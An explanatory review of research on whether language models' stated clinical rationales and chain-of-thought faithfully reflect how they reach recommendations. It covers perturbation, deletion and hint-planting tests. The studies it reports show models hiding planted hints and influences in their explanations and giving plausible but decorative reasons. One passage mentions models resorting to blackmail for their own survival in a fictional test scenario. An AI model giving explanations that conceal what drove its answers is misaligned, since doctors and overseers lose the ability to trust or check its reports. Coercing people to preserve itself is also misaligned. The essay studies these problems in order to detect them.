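Researchers first suspected that strict forms harm reasoning in general. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format constraints cut performance on reasoning tasks by 10–30%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) attributes this drop to forms that can make a model answer before it has finished reasoning. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), whose reasoning tests put a reasoning field before the answer field, argues that constrained decoding should in principle do no harm, since it only removes invalid tokens. But it also describes how harm could arise, such as when a model about to write "89,000" in a field that forbids commas might write "890000" instead.

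Studies from 2026 differ on whether accuracy falls because a model is asked for a structured format or because software enforces that format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking alone lowered the accuracy of six open-weight models by 3.9 percentage points on average, and that enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. Most of the recent commercial models they tested lost little or no accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found nearly the reverse in three models. Asking for JSON, a common format for such records, changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), enforcement improved results, provided that the instructions described the same format that the software enforced.

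These findings can all be true if the effect depends on the model and on how well the instructions match the form. There is more agreement on a remedy. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason in ordinary prose and then convert the result into the form. This makes the recommendation more accurate, but the rationale field then summarizes earlier text, and may do so inaccurately.

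The number of fields may matter too. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), an older model, GPT-4o-mini, solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it reasoned freely, 51% when its output only had to be valid JSON, and 34% when it had to follow a long schema full of redundant fields.

Putting the justification before the answer doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, it raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), models had to choose among statements about a picture, and moving the answer ahead of the reasoning corrected 29 of 500 choices and made eight correct ones wrong. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes how reasoning first can cause errors in such tasks. A model that had correctly judged what was in a picture of food reversed its judgement after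 reasoning about what would be typical of the dish. A clinical model could plausibly make the same mistake by relying on what is usual for similar patients instead of what this patient's chart contains.

### Three kinds of circularity

Readers can't tell whether a reason is circular from the order of the fields, because a rationale written first may already assume the recommendation, and one written afterwards may still support it independently.

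The most obvious kind of circular reason restates the action, as when a recommendation to withhold lisinopril gives the reason "lisinopril is not appropriate at present". The expected outcome field can be circular in the same way. "The patient will receive no further lisinopril" only restates the decision to withhold the drug, so no later blood test could contradict it.

Partial restatement is more common and harder to notice. *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) uses notes from a telephone health line in Alberta, where nurses advise callers whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. For one earache, the nurse's recorded reason was a guideline condition: moderate pain, or severe pain that treatment had not controlled. A language model received the note and the nurse's recommendation and had to explain the recommendation. It mentioned severe, persistent ear pain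 without fever, then added that this "requires timely medical evaluation to prevent complications and ensure appropriate treatment". The quoted part could follow almost any symptom. The nurse's reason is more clumsily worded, but a reviewer can look up the guideline condition and check whether the patient meets it.

An observation can also be circular because the model selects or words it to fit the action. Suppose the woman's chart shows a potassium of 5.9 mmol/L and, from a repeat sample an hour later, 5.1. The model cites 5.9 when it recommends withholding lisinopril, but would have cited 5.1 if it had recommended continuing. Either entry is grounded, so a doctor who checks the number finds it correct. The model can also slant the wording, writing "potassium has climbed steeply" to support withholding or "potassium is mildly raised" to support continuing. A developer can test for this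 by fixing the recommendation to "continue" and having the model fill in the remaining fields from the same chart. If the new observation is equally convincing, the observation field gives a reviewer little help in choosing between withholding and continuing.

In the third kind, the system searches for a source only after it has produced the recommendation. Suppose its query is "withhold ACE inhibitor high potassium". It finds the invented hospital guideline but misses an equally invented heart failure guideline that advises halving the dose at this potassium level, because the query did not describe that option. The citation is real and relevant, but a search worded this way was almost certain to find support for the recommendation.

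How much such a citation is worth depends on how often the search would have succeeded for a wrong recommendation. Take the earlier imaginary validation study, in which 92% of recommendations were right. If the search finds support for 95% of right recommendations and 90% of wrong ones, then the probability that a supported recommendation is right is

(0.92 × 0.95) / (0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.90) ≈ 0.924,

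which is barely higher than before. Now suppose the system searches by the patient's problem, without naming the action, and finds support for 95% of right recommendations but only 30% of wrong ones. The same calculation gives 97%.

### Testing whether a rationale is empty

Restatement is the easiest of these failures to measure. A tester gives an evaluator, usually another language model, the rationale and measures how well the evaluator can predict the recommendation from it. The tester then does the same with a sentence that only restates the recommendation. If the evaluator predicts no better with the rationale than with that sentence, the rationale adds nothing to the recommendation.

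An earlier measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, approaches this indirectly. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. Let C(x, r) be 1 if the evaluator correctly predicts the recommendation from the case and the rationale together, and 0 if it does not. Define C(x) and C(r) likewise for the case alone and the rationale alone. A rationale "leaks" if C(r) = 1, meaning that it gives the recommendation away by itself. The measure takes the average benefit of the rationale separately for the n₀ examples that do not leak and the n₁ that do:

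LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ [C(x, r) − C(x)], over non-leaking examples

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ [C(x, r) − C(x)], over leaking examples

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose that 80 of 100 rationales leak. In those 80 cases, the evaluator is right 60 times from the chart alone and 80 times with the rationale, so LAS₁ is 0.25. In the other 20 cases, it is right 12 times from the chart alone and 13 times with the rationale, so LAS₀ is 0.05. The LAS is the average of the two, 0.15, whereas the unadjusted improvement is 0.21.

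The adjustment is incomplete. The 0.25 may come from restatement, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions how averaging could solve that. If every rationale leaks, LAS₀ has no examples and the measure is undefined. Clinical rationales would often leak, since a good one usually makes the action obvious. Hase and colleagues estimated that 85% and 97% of the human explanations in their two datasets leaked.

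Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use the restating sentence directly. They build a sentence b that joins the question and the answer and adds nothing. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one evaluator, g′, to predict the answer from b, and another, g, to predict it from b and the rationale. The score is

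REV = log g(a | r, b) − log g′(a | b).

Suppose the evaluator assigns "withhold" a probability of 0.5 given the restating sentence. If the rationale about potassium excretion raises this to 0.8, REV is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 with natural logarithms. A rationale that only restates the recommendation leaves the probability at 0.5 and scores 0. One that supports continuing the drug might lower it to 0.3, for a score of −0.51.

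This works only if the restating sentence leaves the evaluator uncertain. With two options, "lisinopril should be withheld" leaves almost no doubt. If it raises the probability to 0.98, even a perfect rationale can add no more than 0.02. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, identified this weakness. Their method instead finds the words in a rationale that reveal the answer, trains the evaluator to ignore them, and measures what the remaining words add to the case itself. They compared the measures on a set of true-or-false questions. Scores are comparable only within a column.

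| Rationale | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, written by people | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined in a sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV scored a bare statement of the answer above the facts that support it. Only RORA scored both sets of facts above both empty rationales.

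Another problem is that language models used as evaluators often solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The researchers chose test cases so that an evaluator that always gave the correct answer would match the tested model half the time. Evaluators that had seen no explanation and no example of the model's behaviour still matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. A capable evaluator will likewise predict "withhold" from a potassium of 5.9 without any rationale. The researchers recommend including more cases in which the tested model was wrong, where medical knowledge alone would not predict its output.

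### Informative but unfaithful

A high score on these measures does not make a rationale faithful. REV is calculated only from the case, the recommendation and the rationale, not from the process that produced the recommendation. When the model copied "withhold" from the ward-round plan, its rationale about potassium would have received the same REV score as if potassium had driven the output. LAS has the same limitation, although it trains its evaluator on the outputs of the model under test.

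In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that for stated reasoning to be faithful, altering a step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the stated reasons, and those reasons should include every important cause. They also ask that the reasoning meet the standards of its field. The measures above don't directly test any of these requirements. In a sample of papers on chain of thought, Barez and colleagues judged that 14 of the 35 medical papers based their methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation.

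Reasons written after the answer can score higher than reasons written before it. In all four of Chen and colleagues' datasets, rationales that followed the answer had higher REV scores than those that preceded it, for example 1.34 against 1.02 on questions about how one quantity affects another. Part of the gap arises because their set-up picked the answer from a list after the rationale, so the two sometimes didn't match. Hase and colleagues similarly found that explanations written with the answer in view had higher LAS scores than those written from the case alone. One would expect this, since text written to support an answer helps an evaluator guess that answer, even when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues found similar average scores for the reasoning of two large models, 0.92 and 0.99, although the first model was right 77% of the time and the second 59%.

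### Doctors also justify their decisions afterwards

A defender of rationale fields can reply that people do the same. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position. An experienced doctor may likewise recognise a sick patient at a glance and work out the grounds while writing the note. Colleagues accept such notes and judge them by whether the grounds are good.

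This reply shows that a rationale written after the decision can still be useful as an argument for the doctor to evaluate, but not that it explains how the system works.

The comparison also leaves out how writing a justification can affect the writer. In the antibiotic trial, a doctor who could think of no respectable reason could cancel the order. When a form puts the recommendation first, the software fixes the recommendation before the model writes the rationale, so a weak rationale can't change it unless the developer adds another pass in which the model can revise. Doctors are also answerable for their reasons later. If one writes that potassium above 5.5 is grounds for stopping lisinopril, a colleague can ask why the next patient at 5.9 is still taking it. The model starts with a new chart and form for that next patient, so its rationale for the first patient has no effect unless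 the software carries it over.

The model is easier to examine than the doctor in one respect, because a developer can run a perturbation test on it. A doctor can't be tested the same way, since they would remember the patient from the first meeting.

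## Tests that edit the case or the reasoning

A developer who doubts a rationale can edit either the case or the reasoning text and run the model again. Editing the case tests whether the recommendation depends on the finding that the rationale names. Editing the rationale, or the chain of thought before it, while leaving the chart unchanged tests whether the recommendation depends on that text. The two tests can give different results, since a rationale that does not affect the recommendation may still name the finding that did.

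### What a fair comparison needs

Because outputs vary from run to run, the developer has to compare probabilities. Let x be the original chart and x′ the edited one. The effect of the edit on the recommendation is

p(withhold | x) − p(withhold | x′),

and the developer estimates each probability by running the model many times. Suppose the invented system recommends withholding lisinopril in 96 of 100 runs on the original chart and in 40 of 100 runs with the woman's potassium set back to 4.8. The effect is 56 percentage points.

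The developer also needs an edit that should make no difference, such as rewording the patient's social history. If that edit alone lowers the count from 96 to 60, the model is sensitive to almost any change in the text, and much of the 56-point effect may not be due to potassium.

### Edits to the question

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest medical test of this kind, which ran 14 models on 200 questions from each of four medical question sets. Nine were open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, four of them specialised in medicine. Two were small models trained to write long reasoning, and three were commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5). Each model always produced its most likely next token, so chance explains few of the changes in answers.

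Some edits changed the patient's age or sex, turned "reports" a symptom into "does not report" it, or replaced a word for severity with its opposite. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose acetazolamide again. That answer may be acceptable, since doctors have also used acetazolamide for the chronic form, but the model's reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, which is a different illness.

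To count such cases, Xu and colleagues define the Chain-Decoupling Rate. Let m be 1 if the new reasoning mentions the edit and 0 if it does not, and let f be 1 if the final answer changes and 0 if it does not. Then

Chain-Decoupling Rate = P(m = 0 and f = 0),

calculated over the edits to age, sex, negation and severity. The 11 models whose reasoning the team had stored produced these results on 10,615 edited questions:

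| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| Reasoning does not mention the edit | **72.9%** | 16.6% | 89.5% |
| Total | 80.5% | 19.5% | 100% |

In 16.6% of cases, the edit changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention the edit. These cases make up 85% of all changed answers, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have had no sign of what changed the answer. For someone overseeing a system, the 16.6% may matter more than the Chain-Decoupling Rate, shown in bold beside it.

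The software counted a mention whenever the new word appeared or, for negations, whenever any negating phrase appeared. In a check by hand, this rule caught 97% of real mentions, but about half of the mentions it counted were false. When a language model judged the meaning of the reasoning instead, the overall rate was 74.3%, so the result does not depend on word matching.

This rate is less reliable for comparing models. BioMistral-7B had the highest rate, 95.9%, but it wrote only about 21 words of reasoning, which left little room to mention anything. Meditron-7B had the lowest, 25.6%, mainly because more than half of its answers changed without any mention of the edit, so its low rate isn't evidence of better reasoning.

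A good explanation may also not need to mention an edit. If a question asks which enzyme a drug blocks, the answer and the explanation should be the same whether the patient is 30 or 75. The response about mountain sickness is worse than an omission because it contradicts the question, but the Chain-Decoupling Rate counts both the same way.

### What the clinicians found

Two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions. Xu and colleagues report that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them, meaning that neither clinician thought the correct answer had clearly changed. Both clinicians said it had definitely stayed the same in only 60.4%, and the stricter of the two called 38.1% ambiguous. In about a quarter of the sample, the edit was a harmless extra sentence that nobody would expect to change the answer.

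An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable and can't by itself count against the models. The only evidence against them in the 72.9% is the missing mention.

The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers. One judged 17.3% of the changes harmful and the other 33.3%, and both judged the same ten (13.3%) harmful. A changed answer shows that the model responded to the edit, but the change may be for the worse.

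Other edits show that the answers did depend on the case to some extent. Deleting a sentence from the question changed 33% to 72% of answers across the nine open-weight models, with a median of 41%. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient drinking three cups of coffee a day, changed 17% to 72%, with a median of 26%. The difference between the medians, about 15 points, is a better guide than the 41% to how much the deleted facts mattered.

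### Edits to the reasoning

Xu and colleagues also kept the questions unchanged but edited the chain of thought. They removed the final answer from the text, then cut the reasoning short, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two steps, and had the model continue from there. Averaged over these edits, the median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and the largest fall was 4.1 percentage points. Seven models were slightly more accurate with the edited reasoning, though only two of those gains were statistically significant.

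However, accuracy can stay stable even when many answers change, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Cutting the reasoning short changed 30% of Mistral-7B's answers, although the model's average accuracy over all the edits rose by 1.7 points. For Qwen2.5-14B, cutting the reasoning short changed 17% of answers, while altering a number, inserting a sentence or swapping steps changed 1% or fewer. There is fairly strong evidence that the reasoning is decorative for Qwen2.5-14B, and much weaker evidence for Mistral-7B.

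Some of the edits were also easy to ignore. The inserted sentences included a reminder about the order of operations in arithmetic, and the altered number could be the label of a step. A model that is unaffected by such an edit may still be using the rest of its reasoning.

Telling GPT-4o-mini that its answer had to be derivable from the steps it had written did not solve the problem. Edits to clinical content or to the logic of the reasoning then changed 4.4% of answers instead of 3.2%, but harmless edits also changed more, 2.5% instead of 1.2%. The answers became slightly less stable, while the gap between the two kinds of edit stayed at about 2 percentage points.

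### Does asking for reasons improve the answers?

If written reasoning helps a model reach its answer, asking for it should improve the answers on average. Xu and colleagues compared chain of thought with direct answers in the nine open-weight models and found that chain of thought changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 percentage points. Three of the more accurate models changed by no more than one point, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.7.

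Other medical studies mostly agree. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), 82 of 95 models scored lower on clinical text tasks with chain of thought, and more capable models lost less. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), average accuracy on clinical inference questions across six models rose from 19.6% to 22.6% with chain of thought, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did not improve and OpenAI's o3 got slightly worse. The study had only 40 main questions, too few to establish an effect that small.

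*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that asking Google's medical model MedGemma for chain of thought lowered its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on 4,183 questions. The change made 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right. In one case of organophosphate poisoning, the model's reasoning correctly named the condition and the antidote, atropine, but the model then chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

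Asking for reasons does not reliably make medical answers more accurate, at least in the models tested, but the reasons may still influence the answers. When asked for reasons, MedGemma gained or lost a correct answer on 30% of the questions, which would be unlikely if the reasons had no effect. The request itself may account for some of those changes, as it did in Sin and colleagues' experiment. Comparing answers with and without reasons is also harder for many current models, because they write a long chain of thought whether or not the form asks for one.

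### Deleting the factors that a model cites

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model had to fill in its reasoning, three to five key factors, an answer and a confidence score. The key factors resemble the entries in an observation field, so the study comes closer than Xu and colleagues' to testing the fields of a clinical record.

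The researchers then deleted each cited factor from the question, one at a time, and asked again. Let C be the set of cited factors, A(q) the answer to question q, and A(q∖c) the answer after deleting factor c. The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of factors whose deletion changes the answer:

CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q∖c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

The average was 23.3%, or little more than one factor in five. The score was 0.212 when the original answer was correct and 0.398 when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

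Their worked example concerns a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had an alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further tests would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can affect the face, the heart and the parathyroid glands. These are the five factors it cited and the effect of deleting each:

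| Cited factor | Answer after deletion | Counted as causal? |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Unchanged | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed to a sign of a blocked bowel | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60. But two of the five factors are circular as reasons. Hypoparathyroidism means low parathyroid hormone, which is the answer, and DiGeorge syndrome is the diagnosis that leads directly to it. Neither term appears in the vignette as Bolla and colleagues quote it, so it is unclear what they deleted. Of the three factors that come from the vignette, only the heart defect changed the answer.

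If the researchers deleted nothing for those two factors, the answer may have changed by chance. GPT-4o-mini's answer was unstable in this case anyway, since it chose a different one, a deletion on chromosome 5, for one of three reworded versions of the question.

The study's figures allow a rough check of how much such instability affects the overall score. Bolla and colleagues asked each original question ten times and had every question reworded. The table compares how often answers changed with repetition and with rewording. The middle two columns are the reported consistency figures subtracted from 100%.

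| Model | Differs from usual answer when asked again | Changes after rewording | Changes after deleting a cited factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For OpenBioLLM, deleting a cited factor changed the answer about as often as asking the same question again. For GLM and MiniMax, rewording the question had at least as much effect as deleting a factor. Deletion had a clearer effect on DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. The comparison is approximate because the repeated questions used a setting that allowed random variation, and the deletion runs may have used a different one. It still suggests that some of the factors behind the 23.3% counted as causal only because the models' answers were unstable.

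Instability could also help explain why wrong answers scored higher. Across the study, Causal Faithfulness Scores tended to be higher when a model answered a question less consistently (the rank correlation between consistency and score was −0.466). Models may answer less consistently on questions they get wrong, which would make any deletion more likely to change the answer. The higher score is therefore poor evidence that the reasons stated for wrong answers were more faithful.

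### Redacting the findings that a model quotes

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable commercial models, namely ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also planted hints in questions and collected ratings from doctors and laypeople, but only its ablation experiment bears on whether cited findings matter. Each model answered 100 licensing-style questions and returned up to five reasoning steps, each of which had to contain a reason and an exact quotation from the question.

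The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with the word "redacted" and asked the model again. They describe this as removing a reasoning step, but they edited the case, and the model then answered afresh without its earlier reasoning. Like Bolla and colleagues' test, this measures whether the answer depends on a cited finding, but not whether the reasoning text had any effect.

Redaction changed the answer for only 10% to 12% of steps, depending on the model. Requiring exact quotations avoids the confusion in the newborn case, because a model can't quote a diagnosis that the question doesn't contain.

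Afolabi and colleagues also compared the share of redactions that turned a correct answer wrong (the damage rate) with the share that turned a wrong answer right (the rescue rate).

| Model | Initially wrong answers | Damage rate | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 8 | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 14 | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 9% | 22% |

The researchers take the higher rescue rates as a likely sign that the models wrote their reasons to justify their answers. But ChatGPT's 31% rescue rate comes from eight questions with five steps each, or at most 40 reruns. For Claude and Gemini, the confidence interval for the difference between damage and rescue includes zero. The researchers didn't report rerunning the unedited questions in this experiment either, and some wrong answers would probably have become right on a second attempt with nothing redacted. The rescue rates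 are too uncertain to support a conclusion about how the models produced their reasons.

### Redundant evidence

A case can contain several findings that each suffice for the answer, so the low percentages in both studies do not show that models left most of the findings they cited unused.

The Causal Faithfulness Score measures whether each finding is necessary when everything else stays in place. Suppose the woman's chart contains both the potassium result and a pharmacist's note that her potassium is dangerously high, and the model recommends withholding lisinopril whenever it receives either one. Deleting either entry leaves the other, so the recommendation stays the same and the score is 0 out of 2, even though the recommendation depends entirely on these two entries. If the model needed both entries to recommend "withhold", deleting either would change the recommendation and the score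 would be 2 out of 2.

Redacting a finding may not remove the information from the case, as in Afolabi and colleagues' own example. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and an unusual blood smear, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The first edit redacts "recurrent bacterial infections", but his several hospital stays for bacterial infections remain in the next sentence. Hardly anything relevant is missing, so an unchanged answer would be reasonable.

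Exam questions, especially easy ones, often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. This redundancy could explain why Bolla and colleagues found lower scores on easy questions. MiniMax scored 0.035 on these and 0.382 on hard ones, though only 23 questions were hard. Both teams acknowledge the problem. Afolabi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on causal influence, and Bolla and colleagues accept that their score could be too low or too high.

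Redundancy also affects edits to the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that removing or replacing a single reasoning step rarely mattered in general tasks, and attributed this to other steps from which the model could recover the answer. A model can also restate the deleted idea. To prevent this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, repeatedly regenerated the rest of the reasoning until the idea no longer appeared in it.

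Macar and colleagues tried repeated regeneration on a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect on the decision, even when every version of them was removed, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The method can therefore distinguish sentences that have little effect from ones that matter but are easily replaced. Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences had much less effect than inserting sentences the model might have produced itself. Xu and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences, so their results may have understated the influence of the reasoning.

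### Which tests meet the objection

The comparison with direct answers avoids the problem of redundant steps because it removes all the written reasoning at once. The models usually did about as well without that text, but this doesn't rule out that the text influenced their answers when it was present, since a model may have two ways to reach the same answer.

Some edits should not change the answer. The Chain-Decoupling Rate partly allows for this, because a model can score well by mentioning the edit and keeping its answer. But it still depends on the assumption that a good explanation would mention the edit. The tests by Bolla and colleagues and by Afolabi and colleagues address neither problem. They delete one finding at a time and count an unchanged answer against the stated reason, without checking whether the answer should have changed.

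A better test uses edits that should change the answer, so that an unchanged answer is an error. *MedEinst* (2026) builds pairs of cases that are identical except for one item in the patient's history. In one pair, a previous collapsed lung becomes a previous blood clot in a leg vein, which should change the diagnosis even though the long description of symptoms stays the same.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested whether reasoning text alone can carry the influence of a misleading sentence. They added such sentences to medical questions and chose 40 cases in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave the wrong answer that the sentence supported but did not mention the sentence in its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at various points, attached the first part to the question without the misleading sentence,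 and had the model finish it 30 times.

Since the misleading sentence had been removed, it could affect the answer only through the reasoning. The wrong answer reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning when the sentence had contained invented evidence, and about 72% of the way through when it had merely asserted the answer. The later rise is harder to interpret because reasoning often approaches its answer near the end anyway, and the study had no matching set of ordinary reasoning for comparison.

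These 40 texts were unfaithful because they left out what had influenced them, yet they still changed the answer. The researchers selected the cases deliberately, so the experiment can't show how common this combination is. It does show that medical reasoning text can affect the answer.

### Removing every stated reason at once

The test closest to a real recommendation involves matching patients to clinical trials. A system compares a patient's record with a trial's entry criteria and either accepts the patient or gives reasons for rejection. If those reasons are the true and complete grounds, removing all of them should make the system accept the patient.

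*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied this test to several matching systems built on language models. One model rewrote the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer held, and a second discarded rewrites that seemed faulty. The matching system then decided again. Let M be the set of rejected cases that passed this check, d the original decision and d′ the new one. The measure is the share of cases in which the decision changed:

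Pivotal flip rate = (number of cases in M with d ≠ d′) / |M|

The rates ranged from 26.6% to 65.0%. With the same chain-of-thought method, GPT-5 changed its decision in 59.5% of cases and the older GPT-4.1 in 65.0%, so the newer model did no better. Another GPT-4.1 system's rate rose from 48.9% to 57.7% when it was explicitly asked to list everything that would have to change.

The test largely avoids the redundancy problem because it removes all the stated reasons together. It also doesn't need a clinician to say which findings should matter, since the system has named the obstacles itself. Faulty rewrites remain a problem, however. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of rewrites valid. If a fifth of GPT-5's cases had faulty rewrites and none of these changed the decision, the decision would have changed in 59.5/80, or about 74%, of the valid cases. Even on that generous assumption,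 about a quarter of the rejections would remain after every stated reason was removed.

Some of those rejections may have been correct. A patient might fail the criteria for kidney function, age and previous treatment, while the system lists only the first two. The stated reasons would then be true but incomplete. Whether reasons are incomplete or false matters to a developer trying to repair the system, but either would mislead a doctor into expecting that the patient would qualify without the two stated problems.

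An approach that takes less work is to ask the model what change would alter its answer, then make that change. On general tasks, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that when models had to propose the smallest such change, most of their proposals were too small to alter the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better at this. It also found that prompting models with a rationale led to edits that looked more like human choices but changed the answer less often, so judging the edits by how sensible they looked would have favored the less effective method.

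Stated reasons can still contain some information about a model's behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), another study outside medicine, people who had read a model's explanations predicted its answers to altered questions more accurately than people who had not. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Explanations that often name the wrong cause could still sometimes help a clinician predict a system's recommendations.

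### From examination questions to clinical records

All three of the main medical studies used questions with fixed answer options, which may hide a real change in the model's assessment. If the options are "withhold lisinopril" and "continue lisinopril", an edit that would have led the model to recommend half the dose may leave its choice at "withhold". A free-text system could also recommend the same action with different urgency, which a test that records only a letter would miss.

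The order of the options can also matter. When Xu and colleagues shuffled them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 38.5%. A clinical system that writes its own recommendation has no option letters to depend on, so results from these multiple-choice questions may not apply to it.

Most of the models were small or are now old. The ablation experiment with ChatGPT-5 and the trial-matching test with GPT-5 are partial exceptions, but neither covers the models that hospitals could buy at the end of 2026, which may well do better or worse. The trial-matching study does use patient records written in ordinary prose, though the model still only chooses between eligible and ineligible. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of methods for assessing these models, calls the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues the closest existing partial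 solution to the lack of clinical tests of faithfulness.

None of these experiments tested a recommendation with all four rationale fields. Bolla and colleagues' key factors and Afolabi and colleagues' quotations resemble observation fields, and the reasons for rejecting a trial patient combine an observation with a rationale. The researchers did not edit an expected outcome or a cited guideline to see whether the recommendation changed. A model could depend heavily on the patient's potassium and not at all on the guideline it cites, and testing only the observation field would not show that the guideline had no effect.

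Linzmayer and Elhadad note that the makers of the leading commercial models withhold the full chain of thought, so a hospital can't edit it as Xu and colleagues did with open-weight models. The hospital can still change a relevant detail in the chart and compare the effect with that of an irrelevant change.

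## Influences that the stated reasons leave out

Deletion tests check whether a finding that the model cites affected its answer. Researchers can also add something likely to sway the answer and check whether the stated reasons mention it. Xu and colleagues had already found that the models' reasoning seldom mentioned the edit that changed an answer.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations gave other reasons for choosing B and never mentioned the pattern.

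Most later studies use a more explicit hint. The researchers ask a question and record the model's answer, b. They ask it again with a hint that favours a different option, h, and record the new answer, a. They keep only the cases in which the model moved to the hinted option, then check whether the explanation mentions the hint (f = 1) or not (f = 0). The result is

Acknowledgement rate = P(f = 1 | b ≠ h and a = h).

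*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models mention a hint in their explanations when it has changed their answers. The rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. For example, if 60 of 100 answers change to the hinted option, a rate of 25% means that 15 of those 60 explanations mention the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues applied the method to medicine. They took the 100 licensing-style questions from their redaction experiment and added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B," when B was wrong.

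| Model | Chose the hinted wrong option | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

It is not very surprising that the models followed the hint. The hint is presented as the correct answer, and a medical student who received the same note from an examiner might well believe it. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to excuse, because the reader sees an argument for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. Claude mentioned the hint more often but was no better at resisting it, and still chose the hinted option in 80% of cases.

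The last column is approximate. Afolabi and colleagues searched the explanations for set phrases, which can miss subtle acknowledgements. They also counted any reference to the hint, so Claude's 51% may include explanations that mentioned the hint to reject it.

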